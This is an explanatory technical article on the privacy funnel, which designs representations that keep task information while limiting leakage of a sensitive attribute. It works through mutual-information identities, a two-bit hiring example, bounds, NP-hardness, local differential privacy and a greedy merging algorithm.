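# The privacy funnel: learning representations that keep task information and limit leakage of sensitive attributes

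## What the privacy funnel asks of a representation

The privacy funnel is an optimisation problem from information theory. It applies when someone holds data about people and wants to share something useful from it without revealing one attribute, such as sex, race, income or illness, to the recipient. Deleting that attribute is rarely enough, because other data correlate with it. A job title and a postcode are often good evidence of income, and a photograph of a face is good evidence of sex. The holder therefore transforms the data and releases only the result.

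X is the input, the holder's original data. S is the sensitive attribute. Y is the task label, which a recipient may want to predict, such as whether a borrower will repay. Z is the representation, which the holder releases in place of X. The encoder is the rule p(z|x), usually random, that turns an input into a representation. Notation varies between papers. *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues, 2014), which named the problem, uses Y for the released data, while *Bottleneck Problems* (Asoodeh and Calmon, 2020) uses Y for the sensitive attribute.

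Machine-learning researchers have since turned the problem into a training objective for neural networks, where Z is a list of numbers inside the network. The name "privacy funnel" now covers objectives that require quite different representations.

### The recipient is also the adversary

In the 2014 setting, a user has private data S and correlated non-private data X, and would like to send X to an analyst in return for a service such as personalised recommendations. The analyst is the legitimate recipient but can also use whatever data they receive to infer S, so the user instead sends Z, a randomly distorted version of X.

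Encryption does not help because the analyst has to be able to read Z, so any protection has to be a property of Z itself. The older wiretap problems of information theory have a trusted receiver and a separate eavesdropper. *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints* (2015) distinguishes these from privacy problems, in which the private information must stay hidden from everyone, including the intended receiver.

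The adversary model comes from *Privacy Against Statistical Inference* (Calmon and Fawaz, 2012). The adversary is passive but curious, meaning that it observes the release without tampering with it and draws the best inference it can. Before seeing Z, it assigns a probability to each possible value of S to minimise some expected loss from being wrong. After seeing Z, it revises these probabilities, and the average reduction in expected loss measures the privacy threat. This measure does not depend on which inference algorithm the adversary runs.

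The privacy funnel's notion of privacy is narrower than differential privacy, the usual standard for releasing statistics about a database. Differential privacy limits how much the output can change when one person's record changes, while the funnel limits what the output reveals about a chosen attribute of the person it describes. Neither concern reduces to the other, and Calmon and Fawaz showed that differential privacy does not in general bound the average leakage of a private attribute.

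### Entropy, mutual information and the chain S–X–Z

Entropy measures how uncertain a quantity is. If A takes the value a with probability p(a), then H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads one time in ten has 0.469 bits, since most of the time a guess of tails would be right. Conditional entropy, H(A|B), is the uncertainty about A that remains on average for someone who knows B. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

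I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B).

Mutual information I(A;B) is symmetric in A and B, never negative, and zero exactly when A and B are statistically independent. The mutual informations that matter for the funnel are leakage I(S;Z), retained input information I(X;Z), and task information I(Y;Z).

The encoder sees only X and independent random noise, so once X is fixed, Z carries no further information about S. Formally, p(z|x,s) = p(z|x), or equivalently I(S;Z|X) = 0, which is written as the Markov chain S–X–Z. Z can still contain information about S, but all of it comes through X. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) used the same kind of chain in *The information bottleneck method* and pointed out that it follows from how the code is made and is not a modelling assumption about the data. This holds for an encoder with no other inputs, though trained systems do not always meet that condition.

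Suppose the adversary's loss for holding belief q when the truth is s is −log q(s). This logarithmic loss is small when the belief gave the truth a high probability. Before seeing Z, the adversary's best belief is the true distribution of S, and its expected loss is H(S). After seeing Z, the expected loss averages H(S|Z). The reduction, H(S) − H(S|Z), is I(S;Z), so leakage in bits is the average improvement in the adversary's inference under logarithmic loss.

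Makhdoumi and colleagues justify this choice of cost function with a theorem. For any cost function whose absolute value never exceeds L, the adversary's average gain is at most 2√2 · L · √I(S;Z), with leakage in natural units (one of these is about 1.44 bits). Driving leakage to zero therefore drives every bounded gain to zero. At moderate leakage, however, the bound can be uninformative. Suppose an adversary guesses a sensitive attribute that is a fair bit, at a cost of 1 for each wrong guess. Blind guessing is wrong half the time, so no gain can exceed 0.5, and the bound is below 0.5 only when leakage is under about 0.045 bits.

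Mutual information is also an average over people and over outputs. Suppose an encoder publishes S outright for one person in a hundred and a blank for everyone else. If S is a fair bit, the leakage is only 0.01 bits, even though S is fully revealed for one per cent of people. Calmon and Fawaz therefore defined a second measure, based on the single most informative output. *Managing your Private and Public Data* (2014) notes that, under logarithmic loss, one measure is zero exactly when the other is, and the adversary then does no better than an uninformed guess. This case is called perfect privacy.

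### The two-term funnel

A constant Z has perfect privacy and no use, so the problem needs a requirement on usefulness. Makhdoumi and colleagues apply the logarithmic loss again, this time to the reconstruction of X from Z. The expected loss is H(X|Z), and the user demands that it stay below some level D. Since I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z), that demand is the same as I(X;Z) ≥ R with R = H(X) − D. The privacy funnel is then:

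minimise I(S;Z) over all encoders p(z|x), subject to I(X;Z) ≥ R.

At R = 0, when the representation need not retain any information about X, a constant representation solves the problem. At R = H(X), the representation must determine X completely, so leakage rises to I(S;X), all the information X contains about S. Between these extremes, representations that retain the same amount of information can leak very different amounts. The problem is not convex, so general-purpose methods are not guaranteed to find the best encoder.

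Other researchers independently arrived at the same trade-off curve with the constraint and objective reversed. Their rate-privacy function, as described in *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints*, maximises I(X;Z) subject to an upper limit on leakage.

The two-term funnel does not include a task. Asoodeh and Calmon give the example of a user who wants to share an image without exposing attributes such as location or emotion. The goal is a representation that lets the recipient recover the original image as well as possible while leaking little about those attributes, whatever the recipient then uses it for.

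### Where the leakage comes from

Under the chain, leakage has a simple accounting. The information that X and S jointly share with Z splits in two ways, depending on which variable one counts first:

I(X,S;Z) = I(X;Z) + I(S;Z|X)

I(X,S;Z) = I(S;Z) + I(X;Z|S)

The chain makes I(S;Z|X) zero. Equating the two lines gives

I(S;Z) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|S).

Leakage, I(S;Z), equals I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|S). The first term is all the information Z retains about the input X. The second is what Z would still reveal about X to someone who already knew the sensitive attribute S; in *Variational Leakage*, Atashin, Gündüz and colleagues (2021) call it the residual information. If the Markov chain S → X → Z fails, leakage also includes the term I(S;Z|X).

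Leakage therefore cannot exceed I(X;Z) for any attribute that obeys the chain, including attributes nobody thought to list. Atashin and colleagues build on this bound. Their designer does not know which attribute the adversary cares about, and so can control only how much information about X the representation keeps, not I(X;Z|S).

Another consequence concerns the way people usually solve the funnel in practice, with a weight in place of a constraint: maximise I(X;Z) − c·I(S;Z) for some c. Substituting the identity turns this into

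I(X;Z|S) − (c − 1)·I(S;Z).

When c is below 1, the second term is positive, so the objective rewards leakage. Information about S is also information about X, so rewarding the encoder for keeping information about X partly rewards it for keeping information about S. A privacy weight below 1 therefore gives a net reward for leakage, though a user may think of it as mild protection. The conditional privacy funnel avoids this by rewarding only the information about X that S does not already supply. *FUNCK* (Machado de Freitas and Geiger, 2022) formulates it as minimising I(S;Z) − γ·I(X;Z|S), with γ positive, so leakage always counts against the encoder.

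### The information bottleneck and the three-term objective

The funnel took its name and some of its algorithms from the information bottleneck of Tishby, Pereira and Bialek. Their question was what counts as the relevant part of a signal. Recorded speech contains far more bits than a transcript of the words, and for someone who cares about the words most of the recording is dispensable. Their answer is to name a second variable that defines relevance, the transcript in this case, and to look for the shortest description of X that keeps the information about it. With Y as the relevant variable, the bottleneck minimises

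I(X;Z) − β·I(Y;Z),

where β sets the price of task information. At β = 0 the best code maps every input to a single point, and as β grows the code becomes more and more detailed.

Makhdoumi and colleagues compare the information bottleneck with the privacy funnel by taking S as the bottleneck's relevant variable. Both problems then search over the same set of encoders, but the bottleneck makes I(X;Z) small while keeping I(S;Z) large, and the funnel makes I(S;Z) small while keeping I(X;Z) large. Asoodeh and Calmon describe this geometrically. When I(S;Z) is plotted against I(X;Z) for every achievable pair, the bottleneck traces the upper edge of the region and the funnel traces the lower edge.

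The three-term objective also grew out of the bottleneck, and it is older than the funnel. In the notation used here, it asks for the encoder that maximises

λ·I(Y;Z) − γ·I(S;Z) − I(X;Z).

This objective rewards task information and penalises both leakage and retained input information. Chechik and Tishby (2002) introduced an equivalent form in *Extracting relevant structures with side information*, without considering privacy. Their S was an irrelevant variable that interfered with a clustering algorithm. In one test, they sorted messages from two very similar newsgroups, on IBM PC and Mac hardware, and used messages from science newsgroups to identify patterns to ignore. Mean accuracy rose from about 55 to about 63 per cent. Twenty years later, Machado de Freitas and Geiger listed the same objective among methods for hiding a sensitive attribute.

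The two-term funnel and the three-term objective both contain I(X;Z), but with opposite signs, which is a common source of confusion. The two-term funnel sets a lower bound on I(X;Z) because the release is meant to preserve X. The three-term objective reduces I(X;Z) because any information in X that does not help with Y is surplus. The symbol R also has opposite roles. In Makhdoumi and colleagues' problem, R is the least information about X that Z may retain. *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar, 2026) turns the three terms into a constrained problem, maximising I(Y;Z) subject to zero leakage and I(X;Z) ≤ R, so R is the most that Z may retain.

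A third version of the privacy funnel minimises I(S;Z) subject to I(Y;Z) ≥ R. Jung (2026) presents it as the privacy funnel in the textbook *Federated Learning*, citing the 2014 paper. It is a sensible problem, and the more natural one for many applications, but it differs from the 2014 problem because its constraint concerns only the label Y and neither requires nor penalises keeping other information about X. The two problems coincide only when the task is to recover X itself.

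| Problem | What it requires or rewards | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Two-term funnel | I(X;Z) | I(S;Z) |
| Information bottleneck | I(Y;Z) | I(X;Z) |
| Three-term objective | I(Y;Z) | I(S;Z) and I(X;Z) |
| Jung's version | I(Y;Z) | I(S;Z) |

The choice between the two-term funnel and a version with a compression term depends on what the data holder knows about later uses. A statistics office that publishes a data set for any researcher has no single Y, so it wants to keep as much of X as possible, and compression would remove information that some later user needs. The two-term funnel, or its conditional variant, fits that case. A lender who passes applicants' records to a contractor only to predict default has a specific Y. Anything in Z beyond that purpose adds exposure without benefit, and the compression term removes some of it, including information about attributes that the lender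 did not list as sensitive.

### A worked example with two bits

A small example shows how much the objectives' results can differ. Let the sensitive attribute S be a fair bit, and let N be an independent bit that equals 1 with probability 0.1. Let the task label be Y = S xor N, so Y equals S when N is 0 and is the opposite of S when N is 1. The label therefore agrees with the sensitive attribute nine times in ten, as a hiring decision might in a firm that strongly favours one group. The holder's records contain both S and Y, so the input is X = (S, Y).

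X holds 1 bit from S and 0.469 bits from N, or 1.469 bits in all. An encoder that sees only X can output N, because it can check whether S and Y differ. The table gives the three quantities for five possible releases. The fourth, "Y or a blank", releases Y whenever Y differs from S. When they agree, it releases Y with probability 1/9 and a blank otherwise.

| Representation | Retained input information I(X;Z) | Task information I(Y;Z) | Leakage I(S;Z) |
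|---|---|---|---|
| Z = X | 1.469 | 1 | 1 |
| Z = Y | 1 | 1 | 0.531 |
| Z = N | 0.469 | 0 | 0 |
| Z = Y or a blank | 0.469 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Z = constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The row for Z = Y follows from the leakage identity. Y carries one bit of information about X. Someone who already knows S learns from Y only whether the two differ, which is worth 0.469 bits. The leakage is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, and a recipient who sees Y can guess S correctly 90 per cent of the time.

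In the row for Z = N, leakage is zero because N is independent of S by construction. N is also independent of Y: S is a fair coin, so Y is equally likely to take either value whatever N is. A recipient who sees N learns whether this person's label and sensitive attribute disagree, but nothing about either one on its own. They could work out Y from N only if they already had S.

If R = 0.469 in the two-term funnel, Z = N meets the constraint with zero leakage. No encoder can leak less, so N is a solution even though it is useless for predicting Y. N supplies the required 0.469 bits of information about X, and the constraint counts all such bits equally, whether or not they help predict Y.

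"Y or a blank" is another solution, which retains the same 0.469 bits as N and also has zero leakage. For a person with S = 0, the label is 1 with probability 0.1, and the encoder then releases a 1. The label is 0 with probability 0.9, and the encoder releases a 0 in a ninth of those cases, which is also a probability of 0.1. Otherwise it releases a blank. A person with S = 1 produces a 0, a 1 and a blank with the same probabilities, so the recipient learns nothing about S. The release is not a blank for one person in five, and it then gives the label exactly, which provides the 0.2 bits of task information. Coban, Shkel and Telatar (2026) prove a formula for binary S in *Structure and Complexity of Perfect Functional Representations*, and it shows that no zero-leakage solution at this R can achieve more than 0.2 bits. The two-term funnel scores this release and N equally, so an algorithm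 for solving it could return either.

The same thing happens at R = 1, where releasing Y leaks 0.531 bits, the minimum possible at that level. A randomized release that publishes all of X with probability 0.531 and only N otherwise, and tells the recipient which, also retains 1 bit on average and leaks 0.531 bits. But it keeps only 0.531 bits of task information, while Y gives the full bit. Someone who cared about Y would lose almost half of the task information by choosing the randomized release, with no gain in privacy.

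Adding a task term breaks the tie. With λ = 3 and γ = 1 in the three-term objective, releasing Y scores 3 − 0.531 − 1 = 1.469, releasing X scores 0.531, "Y or a blank" scores 0.131, and the constant scores 0. N scores −0.469 for any λ and γ, because it carries no task information and is still penalized for the bits it keeps. If γ is raised to 5, for a holder much more concerned about leakage, Y falls to −0.655 and "Y or a blank" becomes the best of the five. It gives the recipient the label for a fifth of the people and reveals nothing about anyone's S.

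The result depends heavily on the weights, and the objective doesn't specify how to set them. Zhong and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by imposing zero leakage as a hard constraint, which removes the need to search for a γ large enough to reach it. Their formulation also shows that a solution may be useless, because a constant satisfies every constraint and, for some joint distributions of X, Y and S, is the best that perfect privacy allows. In the two-bit example, perfect privacy allows a representation only slightly better than a constant. The label leaks 0.531 bits, so any representation from which a recipient can reliably work out Y must leak at least that much, whatever the weights.

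## What can be proved about the trade-off

Most theorems about the privacy funnel assume that S, X and Z each take finitely many values and that the holder knows the joint probabilities of S and X exactly. These conditions don't hold when a neural network encodes photographs, but they make it possible to prove limits that apply to every encoder.

### From leakage to the adversary's gain

The adversary's average gain equals I(S;Z) under logarithmic loss, and for any cost between −L and L it is at most 2√2 · L · √I(S;Z), in natural units. To prove this bound, Makhdoumi and colleagues first take a single output z and compare the cost of the adversary's old belief with that of its best new one, averaged over the updated probabilities p(s|z). Write each p(s|z) as p(s) plus a change. The p(s) part contributes no gain, because the old belief already had the lowest average cost under the old probabilities.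 In the other part, each change is multiplied by a difference between two costs, which is at most 2L. The gain from seeing z is therefore at most 2L · Σ|p(s|z) − p(s)|.

Pinsker's inequality bounds that sum by √(2D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new probabilities from the old, a measure of how far apart they are. The bound follows because the average of D over all outputs is I(S;Z), and an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average.

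The bound is loose even when leakage is small. At a leakage of 0.01 natural units, or 0.0144 bits, it equals 0.28L. If S is a fair bit and a wrong guess has cost 1, the bound allows an adversary to cut the error rate from 50 per cent to 22 per cent, but no adversary can do this. Fano's inequality, which relates the error rate to the remaining uncertainty, implies that the binary entropy of the error rate is at least 1 − 0.0144 bits. The error rate is therefore at least 42.9 per cent, and the gain is at most 0.07, a quarter of the bound. One factor of two arises because costs between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1, while the proof allows a difference of 2L. The other arises because half of the outputs only confirm the guess the adversary would have made anyway, and the proof includes them in the bound.

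Fano's inequality is the better tool when the adversary only tries to guess S. The bounded-cost theorem covers every bounded cost at once, so it is useful when the holder does not know what the adversary stands to gain.

### The least possible leakage

In the leakage identity, I(S;Z) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|S), the last term cannot exceed H(X|S), the uncertainty about X of someone who already knows S. Hence

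I(S;Z) ≥ I(X;Z) − H(X|S),

with equality exactly when S and Z together determine X. H(X|S) works as an allowance: it is the most information about X that any encoder could release free of leakage.

In the two-bit example, the allowance is 0.469 bits. X, Y, N and "Y or a blank" all achieve the lower bound, because S and any one of them together determine the whole record.

Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017), in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, studied the whole funnel curve, which gives the least leakage for each amount t of retained input information. They proved that an encoder with at most one more output than X has values can reach every point on it. The curve lies between two lines:

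max{t − H(X|S), 0} ≤ least leakage ≤ t · I(S;X)/H(X).

The holder can reach the upper line by publishing X with probability t/H(X) and a blank otherwise. Randomization also explains why the curve is convex. Given any two encoders, the holder can choose between them at random and tell the recipient which one produced the output. The retained information and the leakage are then weighted averages of the two encoders' values. Convexity means that each further bit retained adds at least as much leakage as the one before it.

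Each line is the exact curve for some distributions. If X consists of S and an independent part W, the curve follows the lower line, which stays at zero until t = H(W) and then rises by one bit for each further bit retained. The two-bit example is such a case, with W = N. If X is a function of S, all the information an encoder retains about X is also information about S, so the curve follows the upper line.

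### Flipping the label or erasing it

Suppose the encoder in the two-bit example sees only the label Y, so the input X is Y itself. To convey 0.278 bits about Y, the holder can flip it with probability 0.2 before releasing it, or release it unchanged with probability 0.278 and release a blank otherwise.

| | Flip Y with probability 0.2 | Release Y 27.8% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Information about Y | 0.278 bits | 0.278 bits |
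| Leakage about S | 0.173 bits | 0.148 bits |
| Recipient guesses Y correctly | 80% | 64% |
| Recipient guesses S correctly | 74% | 61% |

Flipping leaks more because of how the recipient's uncertainty about S depends on their uncertainty about Y. Let u be the remaining uncertainty about Y after one particular output, between 0 and 1 bit. Since S differs from Y one time in ten, u determines the remaining uncertainty about S, written g(u). A recipient who is certain of Y still has g(0) = 0.469 bits of uncertainty about S, and one who knows nothing about Y has g(1) = 1 bit. Mrs. Gerber's lemma shows that g is convex, so its graph lies below the straight line between those two points.

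Any encoder that conveys 0.278 bits about Y leaves an average u of 0.722, and its leakage is 1 minus the average of g(u). Because g is convex, that average is smallest when u is the same for every output. Flipping makes u the same for every output, leaving 0.722 bits of uncertainty about Y and 0.827 about S. The leakage is therefore 0.173 bits, the most any encoder can leak at this level. The average of g(u) is largest when u takes only its extreme values, 0 and 1. This happens with erasing, because the recipient either knows Y or knows nothing about it. The average is then 0.278 × 0.469 + 0.722 × 1 = 0.852, so the leakage is 0.148 bits, the least possible.

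Flipping therefore solves the information bottleneck with S as the relevant variable, where the aim is to learn as much as possible about S from a short description of Y. Bruno and Vaccaro (2026), in *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard*, list this among the few cases with an exact solution and credit it to Mrs. Gerber's lemma. Erasing solves the funnel, where the aim is to reveal as little as possible about S while keeping a required amount of information about Y.

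What the encoder can see matters more than the choice of noise, which saves only 0.025 bits here. Erasing lies on the upper line of Calmon and colleagues, so an encoder that sees only Y has the worst curve the theory allows, while one that sees both S and Y has the best. To convey 0.2 bits about the label, the first must leak 0.106 bits, while the second can use "Y or a blank" and leak nothing. Deleting the sensitive attribute before building the encoder may therefore make that attribute harder to hide.

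### When zero leakage leaves something to release

Z is independent of S when p(z|s) is the same for every group s. Calmon and colleagues show that such a Z can still carry information about X exactly when there is a function f(x), not zero everywhere, whose average is zero within every group. Given such an f, the encoder can output the result of a coin toss that lands heads with probability ½ + εf(x), with ε > 0 small enough to keep this between 0 and 1. Every group then gets heads half the time, so the result is independent of S, but the probability of heads depends on x. Conversely, if some zero-leakage Z depends on X, then p(z|x) − p(z) is such a function for at least one output z.

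The test has one equation for each group and one unknown for each value of X, so a solution always exists when X has more values than S. This is true of most real records. A photograph, for example, has far more possible values than sex does. A solution may allow little information to be released, though, and the amount that Calmon and colleagues guarantee shrinks towards zero as the rarest value of X becomes rarer. When X is binary and depends on S, as with the encoder that sees only Y, there is no solution, and the only way to achieve zero leakage is to release nothing.

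In theory, encoding many people together can reduce leakage relative to the information retained. Calmon and colleagues define a number δ. When X has no more values than S, δ is the smallest share of variance that S explains in any function of X. They show that the best achievable ratio of leakage to retained information is at most δ, and that for n independent people δ becomes δⁿ. For the encoder that sees only Y, δ is 0.64 for one person and 0.0115 for ten. One encoder for ten people releases a single bit for whether the number of 1s among their labels is odd or even. This retains a full bit about the ten labels and leaks 0.008 bits about the ten sensitive attributes. But it is useless for predicting any one person's label, because the number of 1s among the other nine is equally likely to be odd or even.

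A zero-leakage release can retain at most H(X|S) bits of information about X. Coban and colleagues worked out exactly when an encoder that sees only X can reach this limit. Each value of X must be equally probable in all the groups where it occurs, and this is sufficient if S or X has only two values. In general, it must also be possible to generate the data by drawing, without looking at S, a set of X-values of which each group can produce exactly one, and then using S to pick the one that occurs. The release Z identifies which set was drawn. It is independent of S by construction, and together with S it determines X.

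Their counterexample has three groups and three values a, b and c. Group 1 produces a or b, group 2 produces a or c, and group 3 produces b or c, each with probability ½. Every value is equally probable wherever it occurs, but no collection of values contains exactly one from each group, because a single value misses a group and any two occur together in some group. The allowance H(X|S) is one bit. Yet Calmon and colleagues' test requires f(a) + f(b), f(a) + f(c) and f(b) + f(c) all to be zero, which forces f to be zero everywhere. A representation with zero leakage therefore carries no information about X, which the lower bound does not show.

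Coban and colleagues' condition depends on how X is distributed within each group but not on the size of the groups, so the guarantee still holds if the population mix changes. They also cite an older result that an encoder that sees S as well as X can always retain at least H(X|S) − log₂(I(S;X) + 1) − 4 bits with zero leakage. Subtracting 4 bits makes this bound trivial for small tables, but for a record with hundreds of bits, the encoder can retain nearly all of the H(X|S) allowance.

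None of these results concerns a particular task. Each output of the encoder shifts the probabilities of X, and zero leakage means that no shift changes the probabilities of S. For a task label Y, a useful zero-leakage release exists when at least one permitted shift changes the probabilities of Y. Zhong and colleagues require the shift to be orthogonal to every shift that leaves the probabilities of Y unchanged, which is sufficient but not necessary.

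They also define a critical rate, the smallest I(X;Z) at which a zero-leakage release can reach the maximum task information. In the two-bit example the maximum is 0.2 bits. Apart from trivial relabellings, only the "Y or a blank" release reaches it, so the critical rate is that release's I(X;Z), 0.469 bits. A holder who also caps I(X;Z) below 0.469 bits has to give up some task information.

### Finding the optimum is NP-hard

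Bruno and Vaccaro proved that computing the funnel's optimal value is NP-hard. The problem is to decide, given a table of probabilities for S and X and two numbers r and θ, whether any encoder retains at least r bits about X and leaks at most θ bits about S. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, would yield a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the optimal leakage to within 1/(4|X|²) bits on every table, where |X| is the number of values X can take.

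The proof converts a known hard problem, CLIQUE, into a funnel problem. CLIQUE is the problem of deciding whether a graph contains k points that are all joined to one another. Bruno and Vaccaro enlarge the graph by adding a separate set of k − 3 new points for each of its E edges and joining them to one another and to the edge's two endpoints. Each edge and its new points then form a clique of size k − 1, and no new clique of size k appears. X is a random edge of the enlarged graph, with a direction. S is either X itself or an unordered pair containing X and another edge that cannot lie in the same clique as X.

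An encoder that outputs a clique containing X leaks exactly the lower bound, I(X;Z) − H(X|S). If S leaves two candidates for X, only one can be in the clique, so S and Z together determine X. Outputting the private clique retains log₂E bits. If the original graph has a clique of size k, the encoder can sometimes output that one instead. This larger clique contains more edges, so outputting it reveals less about X, and the encoder still leaks only the lower bound while retaining slightly less than log₂E bits. If the graph has no such clique, every encoder that retains less than log₂E bits leaks more than the lower bound. With r set just below log₂E, the optimal leakage in the two cases differs by at least 5/(8|X|²) bits, so computing it accurately enough would solve CLIQUE.

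This hardness result is for the worst case, and Bruno and Vaccaro constructed their tables to prove it. In those tables, S can have up to about |X|² values, while in most applications it has two or a few. The theorem does not show that the funnel is hard when S is binary. Similarly, Coban and colleagues' zero-leakage question is NP-complete in general, but their algorithm solves it in polynomial time when the number of groups is fixed.

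The margin is also tiny. For an X with 100 values it is 0.000025 bits, far below anything a data holder would care about, and the theorem does not exclude a fast algorithm that always comes within 0.01 bits. A holder can easily calculate exactly what a given encoder leaks, by summing over the table, without knowing whether a better encoder exists. For instance, Makhdoumi and colleagues' merging algorithm makes the best available merge at each step, with no guarantee about the final result.

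Replacing the constraint with a weight β gives the problem of minimising I(S;Z) − β·I(X;Z), which is NP-hard for every fixed rational β between 0 and 1. When β is 1 or more, the lower bound implies that releasing X itself is optimal. This is equivalent to maximising I(X;Z) − c·I(S;Z) with privacy weight c = 1/β, so releasing X is optimal whenever c is 1 or less.

### Averages and worst cases

Mutual information is an average, so it can be small even when an encoder fully reveals S for a few people. An encoder that publishes a fair bit S for one person in 1,000 and a blank for everyone else leaks 0.001 bits.

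Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2020), in *The Privacy Funnel from the Viewpoint of Local Differential Privacy*, replaces the average with a limit that holds for every output. An encoder satisfies ε-local differential privacy with respect to S if, for every output z and every two groups s and s′,

p(z|s) ≤ e^ε · p(z|s′).

No output may be much more probable for one group than for another. The encoder that exposes one person in 1,000 fails this condition for every finite ε, because the output "S = 1" never occurs when S is 0. An encoder that meets the condition leaks at most ε natural units about S on average. Standard local differential privacy applies the same inequality to every pair of inputs x and x′, so it protects everything about X, including attributes that nobody listed, but it usually reduces usefulness more. The version for S is weaker and relies on the holder's knowledge of how X and S are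 related.

Flipping the label protects better than erasing it under the worst-case standard, although erasing leaks less in total. When the holder flips the label with probability 0.2, each output is at most 0.74/0.26 times as probable for one group as for the other, so ε is 1.05. When the holder erases it, a label that gets through is nine times as probable for one group as for the other, so ε is 2.20. Erasing concentrates the leak on the 27.8 per cent of people whose labels get through, and a recipient can guess their sensitive attribute with 90 per cent accuracy. Under flipping, a recipient can guess anyone's with 74 per cent accuracy, so a holder who owes each person the same protection should flip.

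Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg also compares local differential privacy with a related condition, local information privacy, under which no output can change the adversary's probability for any value of S by more than a factor of e^ε in either direction. Local information privacy is easier to optimise. For tables with five values of X and two of S, at ε = 0.5, finding the best encoder took 0.02 seconds on average, against 133 seconds under local differential privacy. The difference in retained information was small.

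Neither standard protects against an adversary who knows something else about the person. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg gives the example of releasing people's heights when the sensitive attribute is obesity. Height alone reveals little about obesity, but someone who already knows a person's weight can combine the two. In the two-bit example, releasing N satisfies the inequality above with ε = 0. But S equals Y xor N, so anyone who knows the person's label, such as a colleague who knows who got the job, can compute S exactly. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg addresses this by requiring the limit to hold no matter which of a person's other attributes the adversary knows. Finding encoders that meet this requirement took several hundred times as long.

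### The cost in accuracy

When the task label differs between groups, hiding the group must make predictions worse. Zhao, Chi and colleagues, in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, a paper from the 2020 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, put a number on this for a binary S and a binary label. They measure the adversary's advantage A as the largest gap, over all ways of guessing S from Z, between how often the guess is 1 for people with S = 1 and how often it is 1 for people with S = 0. Let Err₀ and Err₁ be the error rates of a label predictor in the two groups, and let J be the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the groups' label distributions, a measure of difference that runs from 0 to 1. Whenever A is at most J, every predictor that uses only Z satisfies

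Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ ½(√J − √A)².

In the two-bit example, J is 0.531. With zero leakage, A is 0 and the two error rates must add up to at least 0.27.

The true minimum of Err₀ + Err₁ is three times as high, and this can be proved with a shorter argument. Any label predictor that uses only Z can serve as a guess at S, so the rates at which it predicts 1 differ between the groups by at most A. The true rates differ by 0.8, since the label is 1 for 90 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other. Errors must account for the rest of that difference, so Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ 0.8 − A. "Y or a blank" reaches this bound with A = 0, because a recipient who reads every blank as 0 is never wrong about the S = 0 group and is wrong about 80 per cent of the other. For binary labels this bound is always at least twice as large as Zhao and colleagues', because J never exceeds the difference in rates.

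Neither bound depends on the size of the groups, which Zhao and colleagues count as an advantage over mutual information. Suppose that people with S = 1 make up only 1 per cent of the population and the hiring rates stay the same. The label then leaks 0.025 bits instead of 0.531, so the leakage is small by the funnel's measure, although people in the minority are still nine times as likely as those in the majority to have the label 1. With zero leakage, the two groups' error rates must still add up to at least 0.8. The encoder with the fewest errors overall keeps the majority's labels unchanged and assigns labels to the minority at the majority's rate. It is wrong about 0.8 per cent of the population but 80 per cent of the minority.

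## Solving the privacy funnel on small tables of known probabilities

When S and X take only a few values each, a data holder can put their joint probabilities in a table, often by counting records. Finding the best encoder is NP-hard, so most published solvers search for a good one and stop when no small change improves it.

### Merging values one pair at a time

Makhdoumi and colleagues first considered reusing the standard iterative algorithm for the information bottleneck. That algorithm finds points where the weighted objective is flat, which may be minima or maxima. Only one kind solves the funnel, so they wrote a greedy algorithm instead.

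It starts with Z = X, which retains everything. It then considers every pair of values of Z and calculates what would happen if the encoder gave both the same output. It rules out any pair whose merger would push I(X;Z) below R, merges the remaining pair that lowers leakage most, and repeats until no permitted pair is left. The calculation is cheap, because a merger changes only the two values involved. If these have probabilities p₁ and p₂, leakage falls by

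(p₁ + p₂)·H(S | either value) − p₁·H(S | value 1) − p₂·H(S | value 2).

In the two-bit example, X = (S, Y) has four values. (0,0) and (1,1) have probability 0.45 each, and (0,1) and (1,0) have 0.05 each. Every value reveals S, so the last two terms of the formula are zero at the first step. The algorithm first merges (0,0) with (1,1), which makes S equally likely to be 0 or 1 for 90 per cent of people. This reduces leakage from 1 bit to 0.1 bits and retained input information from 1.469 bits to 0.569 bits. The next best merger, (0,0) with (1,0), would only reduce leakage to 0.766 bits. The algorithm then merges the two rare values, which gives Z = N, the bit that records whether S and Y differ, with zero leakage and 0.469 bits retained.

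That run needs R to be 0.469 or less. A higher R blocks some of the mergers:

| R | What the greedy algorithm returns | Its leakage | Least possible leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.469 | N | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (0,0) and (1,1) merged | 0.1 | 0.031 |
| 0.6 | Y | 0.531 | 0.131 |
| 1 | Y | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 1.2 | (0,0) and (1,0) merged | 0.766 | 0.731 |

At R = 0.6 the algorithm leaks four times as much as it needs to. Merging (0,0) with (1,1) would leave only 0.569 bits, so the algorithm has to merge values that share a label and ends at Z = Y. At every R, the greedy result is the best of the 15 ways to group the four values, so choosing different mergers would not help. The algorithm leaks more than necessary because merging always produces a deterministic encoder, which sends each x to a single output.

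The holder can fix this by choosing between two encoders at random and announcing the choice. If the holder merges (0,0) with (1,1) 93 per cent of the time and releases Y otherwise, the mixture retains 0.6 bits and leaks 0.131 bits, the least possible for that amount retained. Erasure is also such a mixture, between Y and a constant, so merging alone cannot produce it.

The greedy algorithm can also miss the best grouping, since it never undoes a merge. Suppose X has four values. Values a and b occur only when S = 0 and have probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, while c and d occur only when S = 1 and have probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. With R = 0.95, the algorithm merges a with c, because that lowers leakage most. Any further merge would violate the constraint, so the algorithm stops with a leakage of 0.310 bits. Grouping a with d and b with c also meets the constraint and leaks only 0.125 bits.

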